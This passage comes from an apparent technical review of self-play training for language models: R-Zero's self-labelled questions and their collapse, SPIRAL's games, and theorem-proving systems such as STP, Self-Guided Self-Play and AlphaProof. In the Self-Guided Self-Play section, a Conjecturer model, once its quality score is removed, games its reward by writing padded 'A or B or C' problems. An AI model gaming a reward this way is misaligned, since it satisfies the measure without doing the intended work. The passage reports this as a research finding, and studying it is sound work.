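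Even studies that favor sharpening contain results that fit it poorly. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1B model through training on grade-school arithmetic. A simple classifier could detect planted errors from the model's internal activity equally well throughout, which they take as evidence that its reasoning didn't change. But pass@256 rose from 94.5 to 96.9 percent. That gain is only three problems out of 128, too few to be conclusive, and the classifier tested only one aspect of reasoning.

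The choice of reward affects how much training can achieve. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model initially produced a target string about 0.5 percent of the time. Training failed when only exact matches earned a reward, but partial credit for near misses raised the rate to almost 50 percent. The base model already had this ability by the pass@k test, because at 0.5 percent it would have a 72 percent chance of producing the string at least once in 256 attempts. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training can make a very rare behavior common than that it can create a new ability.

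The distinction between new and latent abilities is also unclear when a problem has many steps. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time solves the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. If practice on the separate steps raises each to 95 percent, it solves the problem about 60 percent of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training creates new abilities in this way, by combining sub-tasks that the model can already solve. This is the strongest argument for self-made curricula, because a proposer could supply the easier puzzles that prepare a solver for harder ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. The Absolute Zero Reasoner has not shown this, since its large gains in single-attempt accuracy could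 come from sharpening alone.

### SPIRAL: language models that play games against themselves

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) returns to the older kind of self-play, in which the game is fixed and its outcome can be determined exactly. One language model plays both sides of three zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. The model reasons in writing before each move. A program enforces the rules and gives each side +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

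Some games favor one player, as tic-tac-toe favors whoever moves first. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average result for each role in each game and trains on the difference between the actual result and that average. If the first player averages +0.2, a win (+1) counts as 0.8 and a loss (−1) as −1.2. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and it gave only its moves.

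Liu and colleagues then tested the models on eight sets of mathematics and general reasoning problems. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker 8B, base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
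| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, already trained to reason | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation on average for every model, though imitation alone produced more than half the gain for both Qwen3 models. Results also depended on the opponent. Training against an opponent that moved at random led to collapse. Against a fixed Gemini model, the learner's win rate rose from 0 to 62.5 percent, but its reasoning scores levelled off. In self-play, the learner's win rate against a slightly earlier version of itself stayed between 50 and 53 percent, so the games stayed about as hard as before.

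It is less clear what the models learned from the games. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the 4B model's score from 34.0 to 43.4, nearly as much as training on all three games together. Kuhn poker is simple enough to solve by hand, and it contains no geometry and very little algebra. The games seem more likely to have encouraged useful habits the model already had, such as working through cases one at a time, than to have taught it mathematics. Liu and colleagues used another language model to look for this habit, and found it in 72 percent of games late in training and 71 percent of mathematics solutions. The two models that had already received further training gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points, which fits this explanation because they probably had fewer unused habits to bring out.

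SPIRAL's referee is as reliable as AlphaZero's, but its games are far simpler. Two perfect players always draw at tic-tac-toe, so a model that plays perfectly can learn nothing more from playing itself. SPIRAL would then need people to supply new games. The Absolute Zero Reasoner can keep writing new programs, but it depends on its own proposer to make them worth solving.

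## R-Zero: a language model that sets and marks its own questions

Absolute Zero can only set questions that a Python interpreter can mark. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does not use one. One copy of a language model writes mathematics questions in English, a second copy answers each question several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. The model therefore supplies both its tasks and its verifier, which neither AlphaZero nor Absolute Zero did.

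### How the loop works

Both copies start from the same base model, and R-Zero trains them in turn. Each iteration has three steps:

1. The proposer writes questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. Training adjusts the proposer towards questions that earn a higher reward.
2. The updated proposer writes 8,000 new questions. The solver again answers each one ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. R-Zero keeps the questions on which three to seven answers match the label.
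3. The solver trains on those questions, with a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 for any other.

The proposer's reward is

1 − 2|p − 1/2|

where *p* is the share of the solver's answers that agree with the most common one. The reward is 1 when half the answers agree and 0 when all of them do. R-Zero then subtracts a penalty for repetition, equal to the share of the batch taken up by similarly worded questions. If 4 questions in a batch of 16 are nearly identical, each of them loses 0.25.

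Unlike Absolute Zero's solve rate, *p* measures only how often the solver's answers agree with each other, not how often they are correct. Training on the majority answer can still make the solver more reliable, because a majority vote is usually more accurate than a single answer. For example, if the solver finds the correct answer 40 percent of the time and spreads its other attempts across many different wrong answers, the correct answer will usually win the vote.

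The method fails when the solver keeps making the same mistake. In a simplified example, the solver answers a question eight times. The correct answer is 12, but the solver says 15 five times, 12 twice and 10 once. The label is therefore 15, *p* is 5/8 or 0.625, and the proposer earns 1 − 2 × 0.125 = 0.75 for a question with the wrong label. The question also passes the filter because the agreement is moderate.

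If the solver's answers split the same way during training, the average reward is 0.625. The training algorithm subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which is about 0.48. Each answer of 15 counts as +0.77, and each of the others, including the two correct ones, as −1.29, so training makes 15 more likely and 12 less likely. Nothing inside the loop can reveal that 15 is wrong, and if the solver eventually gives that answer every time, *p* reaches 1 and the question looks too easy to be worth setting again.

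Agreement also can't distinguish a hard question from a badly written one, because both split the solver's answers. R-Zero's filter discards questions with very low agreement, which removes some of the worst-written ones.

### Early gains and falling label accuracy

Over three iterations, R-Zero raised the average score of Qwen3 4B on seven sets of mathematics problems from 42.6 to 49.1. The 8B model gained about five points. Training the 4B model on human-labelled mathematics problems instead gave almost the same score, 49.0. All four models that Huang and colleagues tested scored between one and four points higher in mathematics with R-Zero than with Absolute Zero, probably because R-Zero trains on mathematics and Absolute Zero trains on code. In the short run, then, relevant questions with imperfect labels can improve a model more than less relevant questions with perfect labels.

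As training went on, the questions got harder and their labels became less accurate. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each iteration and treated the answers of GPT-4o, a stronger model, as correct. By this standard, 79 percent of the labels were right in the first iteration, 69 percent in the second and 63 percent in the third. The first-iteration solver's accuracy fell from 59 to 47 percent over the same three sets, which confirms that the later questions were harder. GPT-4o makes mistakes too, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the decline in label accuracy is what one would expect, because a vote is least reliable on questions at the edge of the solver's ability, which are the ones the proposer is rewarded most for finding.

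*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar decline over five iterations. In this version of R-Zero, the proposer gave an answer with each question, and the solver trained to match it. Depending on the model and settings, 56 to 81 percent of those answers were correct after the first iteration, and 32 to 39 percent by the last.

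### What happens in longer runs

R-Zero's gains do not last. Huang and colleagues found that a 0.6B model peaked after one iteration and a 4B model after three, and that every size they tried eventually got worse. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 4B model's average score under R-Zero fell from 49.1 after the third iteration to 42.9 after the fifth, almost exactly the untrained model's score. The 8B model's average fell less, from 54.7 to 53.1.

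The longest run comes from *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which followed Qwen3 4B for 15 rounds. The researchers had the model answer 500 test problems eight times each. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly, so these scores are lower than the ones above.

| Round | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Different correct solutions per problem |
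|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

Accuracy peaked at round 4 and had fallen by nearly five points by round 8, although Wang and colleagues date the decline from round 9. This is worse than sharpening, because pass@1 fell along with pass@8, meaning the model became less likely to answer correctly on the first try.

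### Three explanations for the decline

Huang and colleagues conclude that wrong labels are not the main cause of the decline, although the worked example shows how they can teach the solver an error. The later studies give this conclusion some support. R-Diverse, for example, still labels questions by majority vote, yet it kept improving for five iterations.

A second explanation is that the proposer keeps producing essentially the same questions. R-Zero's penalty compares only the wording of questions, and only within one batch. A proposer can avoid the penalty by changing the wording or by repeating questions from an earlier iteration. Li and colleagues give the example of a puzzle about chickens and rabbits that turns into one about cars and wheels but requires the same method to solve. They asked GPT-4o whether new questions were equivalent to any of their closest matches from earlier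 iterations, and the share of duplicates rose from 71 to 84 percent.

Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, measured the same narrowing by topic. Mishra divided the questions in MATH, a human-written collection, into 128 clusters and assigned each generated question to the closest one. The base model's questions fell into 89 clusters and R-Zero's into 65. One cluster held 951 questions, nearly all of them asking when one polynomial is divisible by another.

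Dineen and colleagues found that most of the narrowing happened between the first and second iterations, while standard measures of repeated wording barely changed. They attribute the narrowing to a difference between written questions and games. To set a hard problem in Go, a player has to find a demanding position, because the rules determine what happens next. But a proposer of written questions needs only a template that reliably makes the solver's answers disagree, whether or not the question is hard for a good reason.

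The third explanation is that the model runs out of new information. Wang and colleagues measure this by training a small language model on the questions and answers from one round, and then testing how well it predicts the text of the next. The cost of a text is the average of −log(probability) over its tokens, so surprising text costs more. The information gain of round *t* is

C_t = (average cost of round t's text) − (average cost of round t − 1's text)

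with both costs taken from the small model trained on round t − 1. Suppose this model gives each token in the old text a probability of 0.5, for a cost of 0.69, and each token in the new text a probability of 0.4, for a cost of 0.92. The gain is then about 0.22. If it predicts both equally well, the gain is zero.

If the small model matched the old text perfectly, the gain would equal

KL(P_t, P_{t−1}) + H(P_t) − H(P_{t−1})

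where P_t is the distribution of text in round *t*. KL measures how much the new text differs from the old, and H measures how varied each round is. The gain can therefore be zero even when the new text is different, if it is also less varied.

In the 15-round run, the gain reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Four better-known signals, including two measures of diversity, gave no clear warning. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they ran other methods for 15 rounds, with the gain dropping below their alarm threshold one to four rounds before each peak.

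The measure is therefore a useful warning, but it doesn't establish the cause. It records how surprising the text is to a small model, not whether the text is true or useful, so a round of gibberish would score very well. Also, if a lack of new information were the only problem, accuracy should have levelled off, but it fell by 14 points. Wang and colleagues argue that continued training on familiar answers narrows the range of solutions the model can produce, and the last column of their table supports this. But if the model had only started giving its most common answers more often, and those answers had stayed the same, pass@1 should not have fallen so far. Some common answers probably changed from right to wrong, so wrong labels may have contributed to the fall.

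The three explanations are compatible. Repeated questions add little new information and give the solver more practice at whatever errors their labels contain. The best evidence that repetition does harm by itself comes from an experiment by Dineen and colleagues that removed most of the wrong answers. They took the questions from the fifth iteration of several runs, kept only those whose answers a stronger model could confirm, and trained a fresh 4B model on each set. Questions from ordinary R-Zero raised the model's average score from 30.1 to 38.2, while questions from their more varied version raised it to 41.3.

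### Remedies, with and without outside information

R-Diverse, by Li and colleagues, lowers the proposer's reward for a question that resembles any earlier one, judging resemblance by method instead of wording. A coding model translates each question into a short program with neutral variable names, so the chicken and car questions produce nearly the same code, and another model compares the programs. R-Diverse also mixes some old questions into each iteration so that the solver doesn't forget them. After five iterations, the 4B model averaged 52.6 and was still improving. Removing both the penalty for resembling earlier questions and the old questions lowered this to 49.6, and comparing questions only by wording lowered it to 50.5.

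These gains may be temporary too. Wang and colleagues included R-Diverse in their 15-round tests and report that performance rose, levelled off and then declined with every method. Absolute Zero followed the same pattern, even though it gets its answers from Python. Reliable marking therefore isn't enough to prevent a decline, and self-play in formal mathematics can collapse even with a perfect verifier.

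Vocabulary dropout is a simpler way to encourage variety. Dineen and colleagues block a random 15 or 25 percent of the proposer's tokens in each batch, except for a few needed for formatting. The blocked tokens change every time, so the proposer can't keep using a fixed template. After five iterations, the best setting improved the solver's average by 4.4 points for the 8B model but only 1.0 for the 4B model. Blocking 25 percent was best for the 8B model and harmful for the 4B one, perhaps because the smaller model had fewer ways to phrase a question. The labels remained poor with or without dropout.

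Mishra's method, Prism, rewards the proposer for visiting neglected topics. It multiplies the reward for suitable difficulty by

1 + 5 exp(−n/n̄)

where *n* is a running count of questions in that topic's cluster and n̄ is the average count over all clusters. The multiplier is 6 for a topic that the proposer has never tried, 2.8 for one with an average count and 1.2 for one with three times the average. Questions that are too easy or too hard still earn nothing. Prism's questions covered 107 of the 128 clusters, and its solver averaged 52.5 on seven mathematics tests, compared with 49.9 for R-Zero.

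That comparison is weaker than it looks. Mishra reports rerunning R-Zero under matching conditions, yet all seven R-Zero scores are identical to those Huang and colleagues published. In a separate experiment on Prism's parts, the topic bonus alone added 0.86 points on a 500-question test, or about four questions.

Other remedies bring in outside material. R-Few shows the proposer a small pool of human-labelled examples as it writes. According to Mishra, this delays the plateau but pulls the questions towards the topics in the examples. In SPICE, the model writes questions from passages it retrieves from a document collection. A passage can suggest a subject the proposer would not have chosen and supply evidence for the answer. *Dr. Zero* (2026) connects its proposer and solver to a search engine and uses no human-written training questions or answers.

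In Mishra's comparison, SPICE averaged 50.6 on the seven tests and the two versions of R-Few averaged 48.6 and 49.1, all close to R-Zero's 49.9. But R-Zero's score comes from near its peak, so the comparison doesn't test whether outside material matters more later, when an isolated loop starts to decline.

| Remedy | How it works | What it brings in from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary dropout | Blocks random tokens | Nothing |
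| Early stopping | Ends training when the information gain stays low | A small pretrained model, used only for measurement |
| R-Diverse | Penalizes questions that need a familiar method | A coding model and a model that compares programs |
| Prism | Rewards neglected topics | A map of topics from human-written questions |
| R-Few | Shows the proposer human examples | Questions and labels from people |
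| SPICE and Dr. Zero | Draw on documents or search results | Facts and subjects from existing text |

Wang and colleagues' own remedy is to stop training once the gain has stayed below a tenth of its first value for two rounds. They also give more weight to unfamiliar questions and answers during training. On the 4B model this combination averaged 53.6 in mathematics, with most of the benefit coming from early stopping. Stopping keeps the gains already made, and adding outside data afterwards raised the average to 55.7.

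### Schaul's conditions for improvement in a closed system

These results fit a theoretical argument that predates R-Zero. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, considers a learner in a closed system, which receives nothing from outside once it has started. An observer outside the system judges whether the learner is improving, but the learner never sees those judgements and must rely on a substitute, such as a reward rule. Schaul argues that such a system can master any ability if it meets three conditions:

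- *Feedback*: the substitute must be informative and must keep agreeing with the observer's judgement.
- *Coverage*: the learner's experience must stay broad enough to include everything the observer cares about.
- *Scale*: the learner must have enough capacity and computing power.

R-Zero is a good test of the feedback condition, with the benchmark scores as the observer and the majority vote as the observer's substitute. The condition failed gradually, as the accuracy of the majority-vote labels fell from 79 to 63 percent over three iterations. Schaul points out that reinforcement learning can correct a learner's behavior but not the feedback it learns from. This is why the solver in the worked example could never recover the answer 12.

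A separate reward model has a related problem. Kuba, Gu and colleagues use one in Language Self-Play, their 2025 method, to score a model's responses to instructions it writes for itself. They say the reward model's quality limits the method. Schaul had warned that a learner can exploit a reward model, and that reward models become less reliable on material unlike their training data. A proposer that keeps looking for new tasks will tend to produce such material.

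Coverage also failed, and faster. The proposer had settled into a narrow range of questions by the second iteration. Coverage and label reliability seem to be partly separate conditions, because R-Diverse and vocabulary dropout broadened the questions without making the labels more reliable, and the solver still improved more or for longer.

Schaul's claim covers only systems that meet its conditions, so R-Zero's decline doesn't refute it. The decline does show how hard those conditions are to maintain, because training weakened both the feedback and the coverage it depended on. Schaul proposes having the learner play many narrow language games, each with a reliable score, and using a further critic to choose which games are worth playing. SPIRAL's three games are a small example, though people chose them. Using more games makes marking easier, but the system then needs good judgement about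 what to practise.

There is little evidence about larger models or longer runs. All these experiments used small models, mostly with 4 or 8 billion parameters, and most runs lasted three to five iterations. R-Zero's three iterations amount to 45 training steps for the solver. Bigger models peaked later in Huang and colleagues' tests, so a much bigger one might improve for many more rounds. A 15-round run on a 4B model can't show whether greater size would prevent the decline or only delay it.

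## Self-play in formal mathematics

R-Zero's solver learned from majority votes that were often wrong. Formal mathematics avoids this problem because a program checks every step of a proof and accepts only valid proofs. Formal mathematics is more like a board game than any other subject outside games, but a learner still needs a way to choose what to practise on.

### What a proof checker supplies

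Most of this research uses Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) treat proving a theorem in Lean as a one-player game. The position consists of the facts assumed so far and the goals still to prove. A move is a *tactic*, a short command that changes the goals. For example, four tactics can prove the statement "if P and Q are true, then Q and P are true". The first assumes P and Q, the second splits the conclusion into two goals, and the last two close those goals using the assumption. Lean's core program then checks the finished proof.

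Lean provides an exact simulator, fixed rules and indisputable results, and a proof found in training is just as valid outside it. Lean is slower than a Go program, though. In early tests for *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) found that checking proofs took twice as long as generating them, so they began to favor proofs that Lean could check quickly.

A prover has no opponent to put it in new and harder positions. It also has no equivalent of the empty board in Go, and Hubert and colleagues point out that self-play can't reach all of mathematics from a single starting position. Someone or something must therefore supply statements to prove, and Lean's rules don't determine which ones are worth proving. Lean accepts a proof that 212 + 305 = 517 as readily as a proof of a deep theorem, so a learner could prove new sums forever without getting better at mathematics.

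### Minimo and STP

The usual substitute for an opponent is a *conjecturer*, which writes statements for a prover to attempt. Minimo, a system from 2024, began with a randomly initialized model and only the axioms of three subjects: propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. The model both wrote conjectures and guided the search for proofs. Minimo constrained the model's output as it wrote, so even an untrained model could produce well-formed conjectures. The goal was to generate statements that were hard but provable, and what counted as hard changed as the prover improved. Minimo could also train on failed searches, using other facts proved along the way.

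Minimo is the closest to AlphaZero of the systems in this section, since it learned from no human theorems or proofs. But it was a small experiment. Dong and Ma note that it ran for five iterations in a simplified setting with a finite set of possible proof steps. Chen and Li (2026) write in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* that Minimo's conjectures tended to become longer and more complicated instead of deeper.

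STP, the Self-play Theorem Prover, starts from a pretrained language model and works in full Lean. Dong and Ma built it because the standard method, *expert iteration*, runs out of useful examples. In expert iteration, a model attempts a fixed set of statements, trains on its correct proofs and tries again. Once it has proved the easier statements, it almost never succeeds on the rest. At one point in a test with another proof checker, Isabelle, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the unproved statements were correct. By contrast, the model could prove at least 47 percent of the conjectures that STP generated.

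Each round of STP has four steps:

1. The conjecturer receives a theorem, its proof and a lemma (a smaller result) used in that proof, and writes a related statement.
2. The prover makes 32 attempts at each conjecture and at each unproved statement in the dataset. Lean checks them.
3. The prover trains on correct proofs of statements that it proved in fewer than half its attempts.
4. The conjecturer trains on conjectures that the prover managed to prove between one and eight times out of 32, provided the proof used the lemma.

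Before step 4, STP removes the 20% of these conjectures whose proofs are shortest relative to the length of the statement, since a long statement with a short proof is probably padded. It also gives more weight to conjectures that resemble the unproved statements in the dataset, to keep the conjecturer's output from narrowing to one topic.

In one of Dong and Ma's examples, the conjecturer started from the fact that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1. It then proposed that (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ for every positive integer n, which is harder to prove but takes similar techniques. Another conjecture was that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1. The remainder is always 0, so the conjecture is true but strange. Dong and Ma suggest that it might still help the model connect algebra with number theory.

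Over 48 rounds, STP generated 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs. It proved 28.5 percent of LeanWorkbook, a set of about 89,000 statements translated from ordinary mathematical language. The best earlier result was about 13 percent. The highest achievable score is well below 100 percent because many of the translations are faulty. Dong and Ma examined 20 unproved statements by hand and judged 13 to be unprovable.

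STP also improved on problems outside its training set. On miniF2F, a test of high-school competition problems, it proved 65.0 percent within 3,200 attempts, compared with 54.9 percent for a version of the same base model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Part of the gain came from proofs of the conjectures, since adding them to the final round of training raised scores by two or three points over training on the dataset's proofs alone.

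The safeguards against repetition only partly worked. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's conjectures tended to concentrate on particular topics even when the starting theorems varied.

### Self-Guided Self-Play

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined self-play over a much longer run. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), gives a language model three roles. The Solver writes proofs, the Conjecturer writes practice problems, and the Guide judges whether those problems are good. All three start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers had already trained extensively on Lean.

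SGS aims to solve a fixed set of 3,323 target problems. In every round, the Conjecturer writes a simpler, related practice problem for each target that the Solver has never solved. The Solver attempts every target and practice problem eight times, and Lean checks each attempt. The Solver then learns only from correct proofs of problems that it solved in at most half its attempts.

The Conjecturer's reward is the product of two scores:

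R = R_solve × R_guide

R_solve is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the Solver's solve rate on the practice problem. It drops to 0 if every attempt failed or if the problem was among the easiest 30 percent in that round. For R_guide, the Guide rates the problem's relevance to its target from 0 to 5, the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and its redundancy as 1 if it contains unnecessary assumptions and 0 if not. The score is then

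R_guide = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

with one exception: a complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score 0. Three invented problems show the effect of multiplying the scores, assuming that none of them is among the easiest 30 percent:

| Practice problem | Attempts solved | R_solve | Relevance, complexity, redundancy | R_guide | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and useful | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 4, 1, 0 | 6 | 4.5 |
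| Related but convoluted | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 4, 4, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Useful but too hard | 0 of 8 | 0 | 5, 1, 0 | 7 | 0 |

The Conjecturer's reward is the product of the two scores, so a problem has to do well on both. If the reward were their sum, the Conjecturer could make up for a bad problem by making it hard.

After 200 rounds of SGS, the small model had solved more of the targets than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model almost a hundred times as large, solved with four attempts at each (*pass@4*). But the comparison favors the small model, which made about 1,600 attempts at each target and trained along the way. A target counted as solved if any of those attempts succeeded. The large model received no extra training.

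A better comparison is with a Solver that trained by reinforcement learning on the same targets without practice problems. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each run to estimate the *asymptotic solve rate*, the share of targets the Solver would solve if training continued indefinitely. The estimate was 7 percent higher for SGS, which passed the estimated limit of reinforcement learning alone in fewer than 80 rounds. Reinforcement learning alone left 1,346 targets unsolved after 4 million attempted proofs. SGS solved almost 10 percent of these, though by then it had made 8 million attempts.

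The practice problems seem to have helped the Solver work up to its targets. Bailey and colleagues looked at the last 300 targets that SGS solved and found that, as the Solver got closer to solving a target, more of the practice problems written for that target were at a suitable level. We would expect this if the practice helped, but the Solver's general improvement could also have produced the pattern.

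### Collapse with a perfect verifier

When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide's score from the reward, the Conjecturer learned to write bad problems. More than 80 percent of them eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with under 10 percent of the targets, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. These problems did well under the remaining reward because the Solver could prove them sometimes but not always. An "or" statement is true if any of its parts is true, so the Solver may often have failed just by trying the wrong part.

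Lean verified every proof the Solver trained on, so wrong answers can't explain this collapse, though they might partly explain R-Zero's. The Conjecturer chose statements that weren't worth proving, and a verifier checks only whether a proof is correct.

Surprisingly, the collapse only slightly lowered the final result. The estimated limit was 65.5 percent of targets without the Guide and 67.1 percent with it. Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1 percent, so this one is only just large enough to take seriously, although the guided version was ahead throughout training.

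Showing the Conjecturer the unsolved targets mattered more. In a version with neither the targets nor the Guide, the Conjecturer wrote many difficult problems, but the Solver did no better than with reinforcement learning alone. A third version showed the Conjecturer the targets but did not train it. This version beat reinforcement learning alone but did worse than the version without the Guide, because the Solver soon mastered the kinds of problem a fixed Conjecturer could write.

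The loop can also fail because of the Solver. When trained with CISPO, a popular reinforcement learning method, the Solver quickly began giving nearly the same answer every time it tried a problem. It then solved most problems either always or never. The Conjecturer gets no reward in either case, and SGS did no better than CISPO alone.

SGS therefore depends on human choices about what to learn. The targets come from a collection of human mathematics problems that a model had translated into Lean. Bailey and colleagues filtered out the easy and apparently false ones with the help of other AI models. They wrote the Guide's instructions after a long trial run in which they repeatedly read the generated problems, identified flaws and told the Guide to penalize them. Those instructions include the rule against complicated "or" conclusions. The Guide also needed 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini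 to learn the right format for its scores.

The Guide doesn't learn, but Bailey and colleagues expect it would need to for much harder targets, because what makes a good stepping stone will change. They also point out that formal mathematics makes the Conjecturer's job unusually easy. A new statement is already a complete task, because Lean provides the world and the verifier. In most other subjects, the Conjecturer would have to build those too.

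### When proved theorems can multiply

Chen and Li ask under what conditions a conjecturer and prover could keep expanding the set of theorems they can prove. They represent all theorems as points in an infinite network and link two theorems if neither is much harder than the other for any prover of the kind they study. The conjecturer starts at a theorem with a known proof and follows a random link to another theorem.

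Suppose that after training, a prover succeeds at least half the time on nearly all the theorems it trained on. Chen and Li assume that its success rate on a linked theorem is lower by at most half that threshold, or 25 percentage points, so it is at least a quarter. Ten attempts then have at least a 94 percent chance of finding a proof. The new theorem joins the training set, further training raises the prover's success rate on it to a half, and the conjecturer can propose another theorem linked to it.

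Their result needs five assumptions:

- The system starts with a supply of theorems whose proofs it knows.
- Training on theorems with known proofs always produces a prover that succeeds reliably on all but a small share, ε, of theorems like them.
- Linked theorems are of similar difficulty for every prover.
- The conjecturer can find all the theorems linked to a given one.
- The network is well connected. In any finite group of theorems, at least a fraction 1/κ of the members' links lead outside the group, where κ is a fixed number.

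With high probability, the number of theorems the prover can reliably prove after *t* rounds is then at least

C × [(1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²))]^(2t)

where *C* depends on the starting theorems and the network. This grows exponentially if ε is below 1/(2κ²). If at least half of all links lead outside any group, κ is 2 and ε must be below 0.125. At an ε of 0.05, the guaranteed number grows by about 18 percent per round, or fivefold in ten rounds. The price is that the system may need more starting theorems for longer runs, about 13 times as many for 50 rounds in this example.

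The connectivity assumption rules out subjects in which each theorem leads only to the next. In a chain of 100 theorems, only two of the 200 link ends connect to theorems outside the chain, and the fraction shrinks as the chain gets longer. A subject where every result leads to several new ones could satisfy the assumption, but nobody knows whether real mathematics has this structure for a language model. The training assumption is at least as strong. It requires the prover to learn each new batch as reliably as the last, however much it has already learned, which rules out the kind of plateau seen in experiments.

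Exponential growth also doesn't guarantee interesting mathematics. Chen and Li note that a prover's theorems could all be closely related, such as ever more complicated arithmetic problems. They therefore propose a second measure, which counts all the theorems within a few steps of one the prover already has. If two provers each have six theorems, the one whose theorems are spread over two areas will have more theorems within a few steps than the one whose theorems are close together. Chen and Li design a conjecturer that favors this kind of spread. It addresses the same weakness as STP's filters and the SGS Guide, but uses a mathematical definition of variety instead of a person's or a model's judgement.

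### AlphaProof

DeepMind's AlphaProof combines Lean with a search based on AlphaZero's. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. The search tries the tactics in Lean, and the network learns from the proofs it finds. Each tactic carries a one-point penalty, which encourages short proofs. When a goal splits into parts, only the longest part counts, so if one needs three steps and another seven, the penalty is seven points instead of ten. Hubert and colleagues note that this encourages AlphaProof to divide problems into parts of similar difficulty.

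Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof began with much human material. Its network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 individual steps from human-written Lean proofs. Its main training problems also came from people. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, usually in several ways, which produced some 80 million formal statements. Experts had formalized about 2,500 problems by hand to teach the Gemini model to translate.

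The translations were often wrong. Shortly before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the translator got 60 percent of a sample of 50 past IMO problems right. AlphaProof could still learn from many of the mistranslated problems, because they were precise statements and it practised disproving statements as well as proving them. Even with a perfect verifier, producing the problems took more computation than the main training run, at about 100,000 TPU-days compared with 80,000.

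AlphaProof comes closest to setting its own problems when it faces a theorem that it can't prove by search. A Gemini model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of that theorem, including simpler cases, generalizations and possible lemmas. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on the variants and the original together, a process called *test-time reinforcement learning*. The table shows the share of problems solved in two sets that AlphaProof had not trained on, one from past IMOs (without geometry) and one from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition:

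| Method | Average computation per problem | IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The variants helped AlphaProof solve problems that it couldn't solve with a 12-hour search. But even the smaller training budget was 100 times the computation used in that search, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the variants rather than the extra computation.

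At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems after two to three days of this training on each. One was the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Another DeepMind system solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

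The model that wrote the variants was not the one that learned from them, and it didn't improve as AlphaProof did. It also worked from 791 examples, each pairing a problem with a variant. AlphaProof is therefore good evidence that machine-made problems can help with a hard theorem that someone has already chosen, but it doesn't show a system deciding what to work on. Hubert and colleagues say that competition problems draw on a fixed library of concepts, whereas research also adds new ones, and they regard mathematical taste as an open question.

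### AI mathematics in late 2026

AI has since moved from competition problems to open research problems. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing problem about the power of quantum computers. Its system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026). Lean has certified the proof, according to *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (Scott Aaronson, November 2026). In December, Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory. *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (Radar Digital, December 2026) credits the proof to a team of AI agents guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

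These results show that AI can now do mathematics well beyond AlphaProof's level, but they are not evidence that training on self-set problems works. An account of how agents found a proof doesn't show who wrote the problems the underlying model trained on. People had also posed both conjectures long before and agreed that they mattered, so the systems didn't have to work out what was worth proving.

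## SPADE and Explorer-Zero: models that build environments or find tasks in them

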